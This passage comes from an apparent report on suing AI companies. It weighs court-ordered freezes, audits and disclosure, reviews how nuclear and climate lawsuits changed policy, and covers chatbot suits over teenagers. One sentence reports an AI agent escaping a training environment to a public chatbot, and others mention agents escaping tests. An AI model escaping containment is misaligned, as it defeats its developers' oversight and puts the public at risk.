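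A court that froze new frontier models would have to define "new" and "frontier". Companies constantly update existing models, so the judge would have to say when an update becomes a new model. The judge could define "frontier" by the amount of computation used in training, which can be measured. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed limit. A limit based on what a model can do would last longer, but a company might have to build the model before it could test whether the model exceeded the limit.

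The judge would also have to decide when the freeze ends. If it lasts until the companies prove their models safe, someone has to decide what counts as proof. Florida's motion leaves that to an outside approver. This spares the judge from evaluating models but lets an unelected private body block them, so the order would need to specify the approver's qualifications, the standard it must apply and a way to appeal its decisions.

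To check that a defendant complies with an order, judges can appoint a special master, an expert who supervises the defendant and reports back. McKeown objected that the Marshall Islands' request would have turned a trial court into the special master of nuclear diplomacy. Supervising a company is less drastic, and judges have overseen prisons and school systems for years. But someone monitoring an AI company would need access to its training records and secret test results, and would have to keep up with products that change every few months.

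#### Who pays if the order is wrong?

A California judge who grants a private claimant an interim injunction must normally require the claimant to provide security, which is money to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves unjustified. A temporary freeze on five of the largest AI developers could cost them billions of dollars, more than any charity could guarantee, so the four nonprofits might have to wait for a final judgment. California does not require public authorities to provide security, and a Florida judge can excuse the state from providing it.

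In California, an order to stop doing something generally stays in force during an appeal, while an order to take some positive step is automatically suspended. A freeze could therefore take effect at once, while a much less burdensome order to hire an auditor might have to wait a year or more. A judge could reduce the problem by forbidding particular tests until an auditor had approved them, but appeals courts look at what an order does, not just how it is worded.

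#### How far the order would reach

The Florida statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* suggests that the order would have no force outside Florida. On that reading, a ban on offering new models to Floridians would work, but a ban on training them would accomplish little unless OpenAI trained them in Florida. The state could answer that the judge has power over the company and can therefore control its conduct anywhere. Judges sometimes issue such orders, but the further an order reaches, the more it looks like Florida is regulating conduct in California.

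A San Francisco judge would have firmer authority over a company that makes its decisions in California, but none over a foreign developer that does no business there. If foreign rivals continued their work, the value of the order would depend on the danger it addressed. Better containment at OpenAI would protect the next company in Hugging Face's position regardless of what a Chinese laboratory did. A freeze meant to delay superintelligence would achieve much less if another developer reached it a few months later, and might increase the danger if that developer were less careful.

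Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI began a voluntary pause after an agent escaped from a training environment to a public chatbot. A company in this position can argue that a judge need not forbid what it has already stopped. Courts are sceptical of this argument when the company is free to start again, as OpenAI is.

### Narrower orders

| Order | What the judge must define | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
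| Freeze on new frontier models | "New", "frontier" and when the ban ends | Enormous cost if the forecast is wrong; rivals may continue |
| No new model without outside approval | Who approves, and by what standard | The approver makes the policy decision |
| No unauthorised access to other people's computers | Little, since a statute defines it | Covers only one kind of danger |
| Independent audit | The auditor's qualifications, subjects and access | The auditor may miss problems or depend on the company |
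| Written risk assessment | Subjects and deadline | The company can write it and carry on |
| Disclosure of incidents and test results | Which records, with exceptions for dangerous details | Does not itself make anything safer |

In 1987, claimants persuaded an American appeals panel to review the environmental assessment for a new nuclear missile, the MX, without reviewing the decision to deploy it. The judges found no exception for national defence in the law on environmental assessments, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987). The full appeals court reversed the ruling a year later, so it is weak precedent. The panel's distinction is still useful, because a judge can check whether officials have considered a danger without deciding whether they should accept it.

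Audits can fail badly. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire outside assessors to examine its privacy controls every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the controls were working. The assessment covered a period in which Facebook had learned, but not disclosed, that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data. An AI auditor would therefore need to run its own tests instead of relying on the company's description, and report to the judge as well as the company.

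Companies can also challenge disclosure orders on free-speech grounds. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because this requirement forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An order to publish the number of times AI agents escaped from tests would be less vulnerable to this objection, since the company would be reporting facts.

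### Competence and mandate

In 1963 Warren Burger, later chief justice, rejected a suit in which eight Nobel laureates and more than 200 others tried to stop nuclear testing. He wrote that judges are "neither gods nor godlike", and that voters can remove their representatives but not federal judges. Lord Sumption similarly called much litigation over foreign policy "essentially politics by other means" in a 2012 lecture published by the UK Supreme Court. He thought single-issue pressure groups had no interest in the compromises that politics requires.

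The complaint that judges lack competence is partly right, because a judge hears from the parties to one case, while a legislature can consult everyone affected and revise the law the next year. But judges decide technical disputes about medicines and aircraft with the help of experts, and they can find that a company lied about an AI model without understanding every part of the model.

Claimants respond to the objection about judges' mandate by saying that they are asking judges to enforce duties the law already contains. California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how far such enforcement can go. In 2019 the legislature passed a strict test for who counts as an employee. The attorney general and three cities sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and in August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered both companies to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. An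 appeals court upheld the order in October, even though it would have transformed the companies' business. In November voters exempted the companies from the test.

The order was drastic, but the legislature had chosen the rule, and voters could still overrule the judge. An order making OpenAI obey the computer-access statute or keep its published promises has the same kind of democratic support. The San Francisco freeze has much less, because the nonprofits rely on the general wording of nuisance and unfair-competition law. No legislature has decided that anyone must stop building more capable models, so a judge who granted the freeze would be the first to make that decision.

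## Have lawsuits changed nuclear weapons policy?

Lawsuits over nuclear weapons have changed who receives compensation, what officials must study before they build, and which disputes the International Court of Justice can hear. There is little evidence that any of these lawsuits made a government give up a weapon.

Crediting a lawsuit with a policy change requires knowing what changed, whether it changed after the suit began, and what else could explain it. Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part because people usually sue when a subject is already controversial, so protests, diplomacy and elections often push a government in the same direction at the same time. The evidence is strongest when a government changes policy soon after a case and cites the case as its reason. A government can respond even to a suit that failed.

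### France moves its tests underground

France exploded its last nuclear bomb in the atmosphere in September 1974, sixteen months after Australia and New Zealand sued. It had ignored the ICJ's interim orders and carried out two more series of atmospheric tests while the cases were pending, so the lawsuits may not have ended the testing, despite what the timing suggests.

Technical readiness partly explains France's move to underground testing. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA (2026), counts 13 tests in tunnels in the Algerian Sahara between 1961 and 1966, so French engineers knew how to test underground long before anyone sued. On a Pacific atoll, they had to drill deep shafts into the rock instead. In June 1974, the French president's office announced that the weapons programme had reached a stage where testing could move underground after that summer's series.

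France was ready to move its tests underground, but diplomatic pressure is the most likely reason it wanted to. Greenpeace vessels had delayed the 1972 tests by several weeks, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website. SIPRI's *French Nuclear Tests in the Atmosphere* (1974) describes the protests of 1973 as particularly vigorous, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France that year. According to NZHistory, continuing protests forced the tests underground, even though New Zealand was one of the claimants and its government website might have been expected to credit the country's lawyers. However, the lawsuits were part of the same campaign, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressure on France.

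The final judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had a clearer effect on what France could do next. In early October 1974, The Press' *No test assurance* (1974) reported from Paris that the government wanted to move its tests underground as soon as possible but had not ruled out more atmospheric tests. The military might still convince ministers that they were necessary, and officials had spent many hours wording one sentence about them. Eleven weeks later, the ICJ held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric tests were binding. France never tested in the atmosphere again, though it might have stopped even without the judgment.

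The end of the case may also have reduced the pressure over underground tests. In February 1975, NZPA's *NO PROTEST* reported that New Zealand's prime minister, Bill Rowling, was unlikely to protest formally if France conducted one during his visit to Paris, though he would repeat his opposition to all nuclear testing. The CEA counts 147 underground tests in Polynesia between 1975 and 1996. New Zealand returned to the ICJ in 1995 and lost, but France cut its planned series from eight tests to six and then stopped testing for good, after protests and consumer boycotts in many countries.

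### The 1996 opinion and the ban treaty

The 1996 advisory opinion did not oblige any government to act, so its influence depended on the people who used it. Later that year, Malaysia proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that stressed the judges' finding on disarmament and called for negotiations on a convention against nuclear weapons. The Assembly has regularly adopted versions of the resolution since, usually with well over 100 votes in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have generally voted against.

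Campaigners also used the opinion. In 1997 Costa Rica circulated a model convention at the UN, drafted by lawyers, scientists and doctors from groups that included leaders of the World Court Project. One of those groups, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. That campaign helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. The treaty's preamble repeats the ICJ's finding on disarmament almost word for word, without naming the Court.

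Supporters of a ban also made use of the opinion's main weakness, which was that the judges had found no comprehensive prohibition of nuclear weapons. By 2014, Austria and others were calling on states to fill this "legal gap".

Still, the treaty came 21 years after the opinion. In that time, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions showed that smaller states could outlaw a weapon without the major powers. Three intergovernmental conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, held in 2013 and 2014, then built support for banning those too. The opinion supplied legal language and strengthened a network of campaigners, but the treaty might well have happened without it.

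The opinion's effect on arsenals is much harder to find. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025, but the decline began a decade before the judges called for disarmament, and most of it came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. China had about 600 warheads by 2025 and was adding more, and in 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons. In April 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that America's nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years.

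The ICJ's opinion probably did not cause the 2013 American guidance that requires nuclear war plans to comply with the law of armed conflict. The United States had already accepted, in its arguments to the court, that this law applied to nuclear weapons.

### Britain narrows the ICJ's jurisdiction

Britain won its case against the Marshall Islands in October 2016. In February 2017 it rewrote its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and the minister responsible cited the case as the reason. Duncan (2017) told Parliament in *International Court of Justice* that the new declaration included two arguments Britain had used against the Marshall Islands. Other states must now give six months' written notice before suing Britain. The declaration also excludes nuclear cases unless the other four NPT nuclear powers have joined them. The government argued that Britain's conduct could not meaningfully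 be judged in isolation.

The notice rule is easy to defend because it gives governments time to negotiate, and Britain accepted that it would have to follow the rule when it sued others. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) notes that Canada adopted a similar requirement in 2023. A state can therefore narrow its declaration for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The nuclear exclusion is harder to defend. Its text, in the ICJ's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), covers any dispute "connected with or related to" nuclear weapons. The British think tank BASIC points out in *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* that this would include a dispute over a British nuclear attack on a state without nuclear weapons.

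Britain may also have been worried about the ban treaty, which other states were about to negotiate. Maclellan (2017) draws attention to the timing in *Britain's uneasy relationship with international weapons law*. But Duncan's statement did not mention those negotiations, and Britain had begun changing its declaration well before them, when it replaced the 2004 version on 31 December 2014, eight months after the Marshall Islands sued (UK government, 2015). The 2014 version excluded any dispute substantially the same as one already submitted to the Court, so the Marshall Islands would have had trouble refiling its case even before 2017.

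Britain's reaction to a lawsuit it had won is good evidence of backlash. The case did not reduce the British arsenal, and it left future claimants with less access to the ICJ. That is a real drawback of suing, although access that a government withdraws after one attempt to use it was never very useful. Pakistan and India narrowed their own declarations in 2017 and 2019, but their motives are less clear because they were also in dispute over an alleged Indian spy. India took that dispute to the ICJ in May 2017.

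### A new review of plutonium bomb cores

A plutonium pit is the core of a nuclear warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency that makes warheads, plans to produce at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In June 2021 four community and campaign groups and a local resident, Tom Clements, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and consider alternatives.

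The agency's last nationwide study, in 2008, had considered making pits at a single site, partly to eliminate redundant activities. The new plan used two because the agency now wanted redundancy in case one had to close. In the US District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Judgment in Favor of Plaintiffs* (2024), Judge Mary Geiger Lewis ruled that the agency had broken the law by not properly studying the combined effects of the two sites or the alternatives to them.

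The groups won one of their five claims, and Lewis dismissed the other four for lack of standing. Those four concerned the risks of an underground waste store in New Mexico running out of room, badly stored waste, and terrorist attacks on convoys carrying nuclear material. No such attack had ever happened, and she agreed with the government that it was "hard to imagine an alleged injury more hypothetical". Clements had standing for the successful claim because he lived near Savannah River and said the missing study interfered with his recreation there. Lewis could therefore rule on a nuclear weapons programme without considering the chance of a nuclear war.

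The claimants asked her to cancel the two-site decision, warning that agencies would otherwise "build first and conduct comprehensive reviews later". The government predicted large job losses if she did. She liked neither option and told the two sides to propose a compromise. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Historic Settlement Reached in NEPA Lawsuit Over Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production*, written by one of the claimants, the settlement of January 2025 requires the NNSA to:

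- complete a nationwide review within two and a half years;
- hold two rounds of public hearings;
- keep nuclear materials and classified equipment out of Savannah River's main building until it has made a formal decision based on the review;
- delay construction of several supporting buildings until then.

Work at Los Alamos could continue because a 2019 statute required the site to make at least 30 pits a year. The Energy Communities Alliance's *NNSA issues notice to prepare programmatic environmental impact statement* explains that the agency could also keep designing the Savannah River plant and buying equipment for it. Under the parties' *[Proposed] Order* (2025), the claimants' only remedy if the agency breaks the agreement is an order to comply.

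#### What has happened since

The NNSA published its draft review in April 2026 and held hearings in five places in May. Coghlan's *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period* (2026) reports that, shortly before the comment period closed on 16 July, the claimants' lawyers demanded three critical documents that they said the agency was withholding. The agency expects to finish the review in early 2027. It still prefers to use both sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Pit Production PEIS* (2026).

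Congress has made a different outcome less likely. Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* that the 2025 defence authorisation act directed the agency to pursue production at both sites, and that the agency said such demands limited its options. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the draft "a retroactive rubber stamp" at one hearing.

On 15 October 2026 the department approved full construction of Savannah River's main building (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*). The approved cost is $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). The settlement restricts what the agency can put in the building but does not stop construction. As the claimants had warned Lewis, the more the agency spends before the review ends, the harder it will be to choose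 another option.

The plant is badly delayed, but there are better explanations than the lawsuit. The NNSA once estimated that the project would cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and be finished between 2032 and 2035. By the time of the settlement, the estimate had reached $18 billion to $25 billion, and the claimants acknowledged in their announcement that production had already slipped to the mid-2030s at the earliest. A later evaluation found that the contractor had underperformed. Congress was already questioning the programme's cost overruns and delays when a Republican senator asked in April 2026 whether the country needed two pit factories.

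The lawsuit's clearest achievement is that it made information public. The draft estimates that the two sites would together produce about 740 to 1,400 cubic metres of long-lived plutonium-contaminated waste a year. This let the public comment on the waste problem, even though Lewis had held that the claimants lacked standing to sue over it. Critics now had official figures to challenge, and one of them, Clements, told a hearing that the agency still had no realistic plan for the waste.

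### Compensation in the United States and Japan

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed certain cancers. Uranium miners could receive $100,000. Applicants had to prove where they had lived or worked and what illness they had, but not that radiation had caused it. They therefore avoided the dispute over causation that arose in *Allen v. United States*, a case the claimants had lost on appeal in 1987.

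The lawsuits probably contributed to the compensation law. They put evidence about the tests on the public record, and after the plaintiffs' final defeat, only Congress could realistically compensate them. Stewart Udall, a former interior secretary who had represented fallout victims and Navajo miners in court, later lobbied for compensation. But Congress had held hearings on fallout since 1979, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had pressed for a law for years, and the Cold War was ending. In 1988 Congress had passed a compensation law for soldiers exposed at the tests, whom the courts barred from suing over injuries in military service. This suggests that fallout victims might have received compensation without a trial.

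The programme paid out about $2.6 billion before it lapsed in June 2024. The Senate had voted to extend and expand it, but the House of Representatives never voted on the bill. Congress revived it in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law. Most downwind residents who qualify can now receive $100,000, and the law covers people in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb was tested in 1945. It also covers people in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska who became ill after living near nuclear waste or a test site. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had campaigned for the change, and no court ruling prompted it.

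Japanese courts had a more direct influence. After the bombing of Hiroshima, radioactive "black rain" fell on the city and the surrounding countryside. In 1976 the government drew a boundary around the area where it thought the rain had been heaviest. People who had been outside it could not be recognized as atomic-bomb survivors on the basis of the rain. Recognition brings free medical care and sometimes an allowance.

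Eighty-four people from outside the boundary, or their heirs, won in the Hiroshima High Court in July 2021. The judges asked only whether the circumstances of each person's exposure made it impossible to rule out harm to health, including from contaminated food and water. They did not require proof that radiation had made the person ill. Within two weeks Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga announced that the government would not appeal and would consider helping others in similar circumstances. New rules followed in April 2022, and officials have since recognised thousands more survivors.

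Suga may have had political reasons too. A general election was due that autumn, the anniversary of the bombing was days away, and the local authorities in Hiroshima did not want to appeal. But the government had fought the case for years and still disagreed with part of the judges' reasoning when it gave in, so it probably would not have changed the rules then without the ruling. The government did not extend the new rules to Nagasaki. In September 2024 a court there recognised 15 of 44 claimants, and the government appealed, though it also offered wider medical help to people in the area.

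### Which kinds of claim did better?

| Episode | Type of claim | Legal result | Policy result | Evidence that the case caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French tests, 1973–74 | Challenge to atmospheric testing | Interim orders, which France ignored; no ruling on legality | Tests moved underground; France's promise became binding | Weak for the move, strong for the legal duty |
| ICJ opinion, 1996 | Question about the legality of nuclear weapons | A divided, non-binding answer | Legal language for UN resolutions and the ban treaty | Good for the wording, weak for the treaty, very weak for arsenals |
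| Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom, 2014–16 | Challenge to the failure to disarm | Dismissed | Britain excluded most future nuclear cases | Strong: the minister said so |
| Savannah River, 2021–25 | Environmental procedure | One claim won, then a settlement | A nationwide review and temporary limits; the two-site plan remains | Strong for the review, weak for the delay |
| American fallout, 1979–90 | Compensation | Ten sample claims won at trial, lost on appeal | The 1990 law | Moderate; weak for the 2025 revival |
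| Black rain, 2015–21 | Official recognition and medical support | Won | Thousands more recognised survivors | Strong |

In these episodes, people who sued over procedure or compensation came closer to getting what they wanted than people who challenged nuclear weapons themselves, probably because governments could meet the first group's demands without changing defence policy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States can pay people who became ill after tests in the 1950s while it builds new warheads.

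That also limits how much such victories can reduce the risk of nuclear war. In theory, compensation could make a government more careful by making its weapons more expensive. But the $2.6 billion that the American programme paid over 34 years is less than 0.3 per cent of the estimated cost of the country's nuclear forces over the next ten years.

Six episodes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all six are well known because something happened afterwards. Other procedural and compensation claims failed. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental study that would reveal whether it planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court ruled four to three that most of a sample group of British nuclear-test veterans had sued too late. The evidence about challenges to deterrence is more consistent,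 since no court appears to have made a government dismantle or withdraw a nuclear weapon.

A fairer comparison would start with every nuclear lawsuit filed in several countries over a fixed period and classify the claims before looking at the results. It would also include similar disputes in which nobody sued. Even then, past success rates might be a poor guide to future cases. In May 2025, eight months after Lewis ruled on the plutonium pits, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to federal agencies over what an environmental review must cover. The NNSA had already settled, but the next group to challenge a weapons factory over its environmental review will probably find it harder to win.

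## Have lawsuits changed climate policy and AI companies' conduct?

Climate lawsuits have made several governments rewrite their laws and targets, but there is much less evidence that the lawsuits have reduced emissions. AI companies have changed how their chatbots treat teenagers after bereaved families sued them, although reporters, senators and regulators were also pressing for the same changes. The clearest concessions on catastrophic risk came from OpenAI in 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to challenge its restructuring, though neither had sued it.

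### Can courts produce social change?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* that significant reform through American courts is nearly impossible. His best-known example is school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. By 1973 the figure was about 91 per cent, but in the meantime Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act and federal officials had begun to withhold money from segregated districts.

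Rosenberg's explanation is that judges have no budget or police, so they depend on others to carry out their rulings. He allows that a ruling can work when others reward compliance or punish defiance, or when officials want to act and can use the court as cover. His critics reply that much of the increase in the South came after 1968, when the Supreme Court stopped tolerating delay and demanded immediate desegregation.

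Michael McCann, another American political scientist, thought Rosenberg was looking for the wrong kind of effect. McCann studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. Unions lost many of the lawsuits, but used them to recruit members, attract press coverage and frighten employers. In Washington State, an appeals court overturned the union's victory in 1985, but the state still agreed a few months later to raises worth about $100 million. In *Reform Litigation on Trial*, McCann also points out that Rosenberg's preface limits the argument to recent liberal rulings, but that Rosenberg rarely repeats this when he generalises about courts.

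Rosenberg and McCann disagree less than they appear to. *The Courts and Social Change*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, limits Rosenberg's claim to courts "acting alone against hostile and powerful social actors" and fully agrees with that version, but the unions in McCann's account were not acting alone. McCann's account also has a weakness, because a campaigner can credit almost any later success to an earlier lawsuit, which is hard to disprove.

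Cummings (2018) compared older American campaigns with recent ones over labour, immigration, gay rights and other causes. He found legal success and real improvement, but also weak implementation, organised opposition and quarrels within the movements. He did not choose the campaigns systematically, but the same mixture appears in climate litigation.

### What *Urgenda* did to Dutch emissions

In June 2015 the environmental organisation Urgenda won a court order in The Hague requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Higher courts upheld the order in 2018 and 2019. The case is the best test of whether a climate ruling reduces emissions, because the judges set a numerical target and a deadline.

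The Netherlands narrowly met the Urgenda target. Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022) put the cut in emissions at 25.5 per cent, up from the agency's earlier estimates of 24.5 and then 25.4 per cent.

Luck had a lot to do with the Netherlands meeting its court-ordered climate target. Emissions fell by 16 million tonnes in 2020. Power stations cut nearly 9 million tonnes of that, mainly by burning less coal. Transport emissions fell by 4.5 million tonnes because the pandemic kept people at home, and warm weather reduced heating emissions by about 1.5 million tonnes. Late in 2020, the government's forecasters had warned that the country would reach the target only if the pandemic had a substantial effect, the winter was mild and Dutch power plants produced relatively little electricity (PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency,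 *Climate and Energy Outlook 2020*, 2020). Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, attributed the result mainly to coincidence and said it was "not because of policy" (NL Times, *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*).

Mayer (2023), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, estimated the order's effect by comparing actual Dutch emissions with those expected if the government had not taken measures to comply. He calculated that the measures cut emissions by only about 1.3 million tonnes in 2020, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 level.

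Dutch emissions were 220.5 million tonnes in 1990, so the target, a 25% cut, was about 165.4 million tonnes.

| Emissions in 2020 | Million tonnes | Cut from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 164.3 | 25.5% |
| Without the measures Mayer attributes to the order | 165.6 | 24.9% |
| Without the fall in transport emissions | 168.8 | 23.4% |

According to the national figures, the court-driven measures were just enough for the country to meet the target, but only because the pandemic had already brought it close. Given the margin of error in those figures, Mayer put the chance that the country really met the target at 69 per cent.

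He also argues that higher emissions abroad offset most of the saving. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade permits, so when a Dutch coal plant closes, a plant in another country can use its leftover permits. A Dutch tax on burning foreign waste had a worse result, because some of the waste went to British landfill sites and caused more emissions there. He estimates that the measures will slightly increase global emissions overall, by 0.3 million tonnes between 2020 and 2029.

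These estimates depend on what the government would have done without the case, which nobody can observe. When the first judgment came out, officials expected an emissions cut of 17 per cent by 2020. By 2017 they expected 23 per cent, mostly because they had changed their assumptions about fuel prices and other factors. That supports Mayer's view that the target was easier than the judges believed. His claim that the case may have impeded climate action more broadly is less well supported, because the order also inspired lawsuits in other countries and his tonnage figures do not measure what those achieved.

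Events after 2020 support Rosenberg's view. The government treated the target as applying every year, but NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023) reports that the country narrowly missed it in 2021, with a cut of 24.9 per cent. In 2022 the government restricted coal plants to comply with the ruling, then lifted the restriction in June to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. The cut still reached 32 per cent that year because high prices led households and businesses to use less gas.

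### Rulings that governments obeyed, delayed or undid

It is easier to show that a ruling changed a law. The German government responded to the *Neubauer* judgment of March 2021 within weeks. Parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65 per cent and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, although the judges had ordered neither. The ruling was not the only cause, since the European Union was tightening its own target and a German election was approaching. But the court's deadline forced parliament to revise the law. Three years later, a different coalition weakened the law by dropping binding yearly limits for each economic sector.

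The most recent broad review is *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), an annual report from the Grantham Research Institute in London. It counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, including 249 filed in 2025. Of the cases brought against governments since 2015, 215 have reached a country's highest court, and more than half of those had outcomes that favored climate action. However, winning in court does not always change policy, and two cases in the review show how large the gap can be.

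South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 that the country's climate law was deficient because it set no emissions targets for 2031 to 2049. The court gave legislators until the end of February 2026 to add them, but they missed the deadline, partly because of the turmoil after the president's impeachment. The ruling still figured in the national debate over a separate target for 2035. Industry wanted a cut of 53 per cent and campaigners wanted more, and the government settled on a range of 53 to 61 per cent. A lawyer for the young claimants believes the target would have been weaker without the ruling. He has an interest in saying so, but the upper end of the range is difficult to explain otherwise.

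Claimants have had less success in New York, despite a clear statute and a favourable judgment. A 2019 state law required regulators to issue rules by January 2024 for cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2030, but they issued none. Environmental groups sued in March 2025, and the regulators replied that the rules would be too expensive for residents. A judge held that this did not excuse ignoring the statute and set a new deadline of February 2026. The state appealed, which suspended the order, and the governor began lobbying to soften the law. By June 2026 the regulators still had not issued the rules.

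Claims against particular projects can have quicker effects. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Finch v. Surrey County Council* that planners must consider the emissions from burning the oil a well will produce, not only those from drilling for it. Work at the well stopped, and developers abandoned a coal mine in Cumbria. But the mine's Singaporean investor brought an arbitration claim against Britain. A government review has proposed exempting low-carbon electricity projects, including nuclear power, from the *Finch* principle so that opponents cannot use it to delay them.

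The backlash also includes proposed legislation. In April 2026 Republican senators introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which would end climate suits against companies. New Zealand's government has announced similar legislation, and the German state of Bavaria has proposed some in response to the RWE case, even though RWE won. A defendant's victory can still alarm politicians if the court's reasoning leaves room for another claimant, as happened when Britain rewrote its ICJ declaration.

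Opponents of climate policy use the courts too. Setzer and Higham classify about 12 per cent of the cases filed in 2025 as attempts to delay or dismantle climate action. In February 2026 the investment company Vanguard settled a suit by 13 Republican attorneys general, who accused it of using its shareholdings to reduce coal production. Vanguard denied wrongdoing, but it paid $29.5 million and agreed to leave climate coalitions. No court had ordered it to do either. The settlement is good evidence that a lawsuit can change a company's conduct, though not necessarily towards more caution.

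### What investors expect from a lawsuit

For companies, the best measurements concern share prices. Sato, Gostlow and Higham (2024), in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, and their co-authors examined 108 climate lawsuits against companies listed in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021. They used an event study, a standard method in finance. The researcher predicts how a share would normally have moved, given the movement of the whole market, and subtracts that from what it actually did:

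Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

After a filing or an unfavourable ruling, the average abnormal return on a company's shares was −0.41 per cent, equivalent to a share rising by 0.59 per cent over three days when it was expected to rise by 1 per cent. For the largest fossil-fuel producers and similar heavy emitters, the average was −0.57 per cent after a filing and −1.50 per cent after a ruling against them.

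These percentages are small, but the companies are very large. In a working-paper version, Sato, Gostlow and colleagues (2023) estimated that an unfavourable ruling cost a company $360 million in market value on average, compared with about $3 million to defend a major case. They warned that a few huge companies heavily influenced the $360 million figure. They also found no significant effect before 2019, and none from filings against companies outside the group of heavy emitters.

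Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Dulak and Gnabo (2024), in *Climate Litigation and Financial Markets*, examined 77 filings and 19 unfavourable rulings over the same years and found that filings did not lower share prices, while rulings lowered the defendant's share price but not its competitors'. Wu and Zhong, in *The Equity Market Response to Climate Change Litigation*, found a larger fall of 2.7 per cent in the eight days after American filings. Investors probably take losses in court seriously, at least for the biggest polluters, but the measured effect of being sued seems to depend on which cases and how many days a study includes.

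The lack of a result on competitors matters for deterrence. If a ruling against one company does not worry its competitors' shareholders, those competitors have little financial reason to change before someone sues them.

Share prices also reflect only what investors expect, and an oil company can lose 1.5 per cent of its value without drilling any less. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. According to Setzer and Higham, lawsuits seeking damages for climate change or a change to a company's whole business have not yet achieved either. Claimants do better when they accuse a company or government of misleading the public about its climate record, and have won more than 65 per cent of such cases decided.

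### Teenagers and chatbots

The AI suits are too recent for statistics of this kind, so most of the evidence is about timing.

| Date | Pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died sues Character.AI | The same day, Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and changes for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
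| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and describes planned parental controls |
| September 2025 | Two attorneys general write to OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI promises to estimate users' ages and launches parental controls |
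| 28–29 October 2025 | Two senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | The next day, Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

The changes that companies announced on the day they were sued must already have been in preparation, because a new safety feature takes longer than a day to design. The lawsuits probably affected when the companies announced the changes, and perhaps how quickly they finished them. OpenAI said at the time that recent tragedies had persuaded it to explain its plans sooner. It launched the parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued.

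The ban on open-ended chats was a much bigger concession, and litigation alone explains it less well. Character.AI had been defending lawsuits for a year before it announced the ban. It did so one day after the Senate bill was introduced, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators. But the parents' cases had supplied much of what the reporters and senators knew, and the mother who brought the first suit had testified in the Senate six weeks earlier. This is the indirect influence McCann described, and the evidence for it is better here than in most climate cases because the same people appear at each step.

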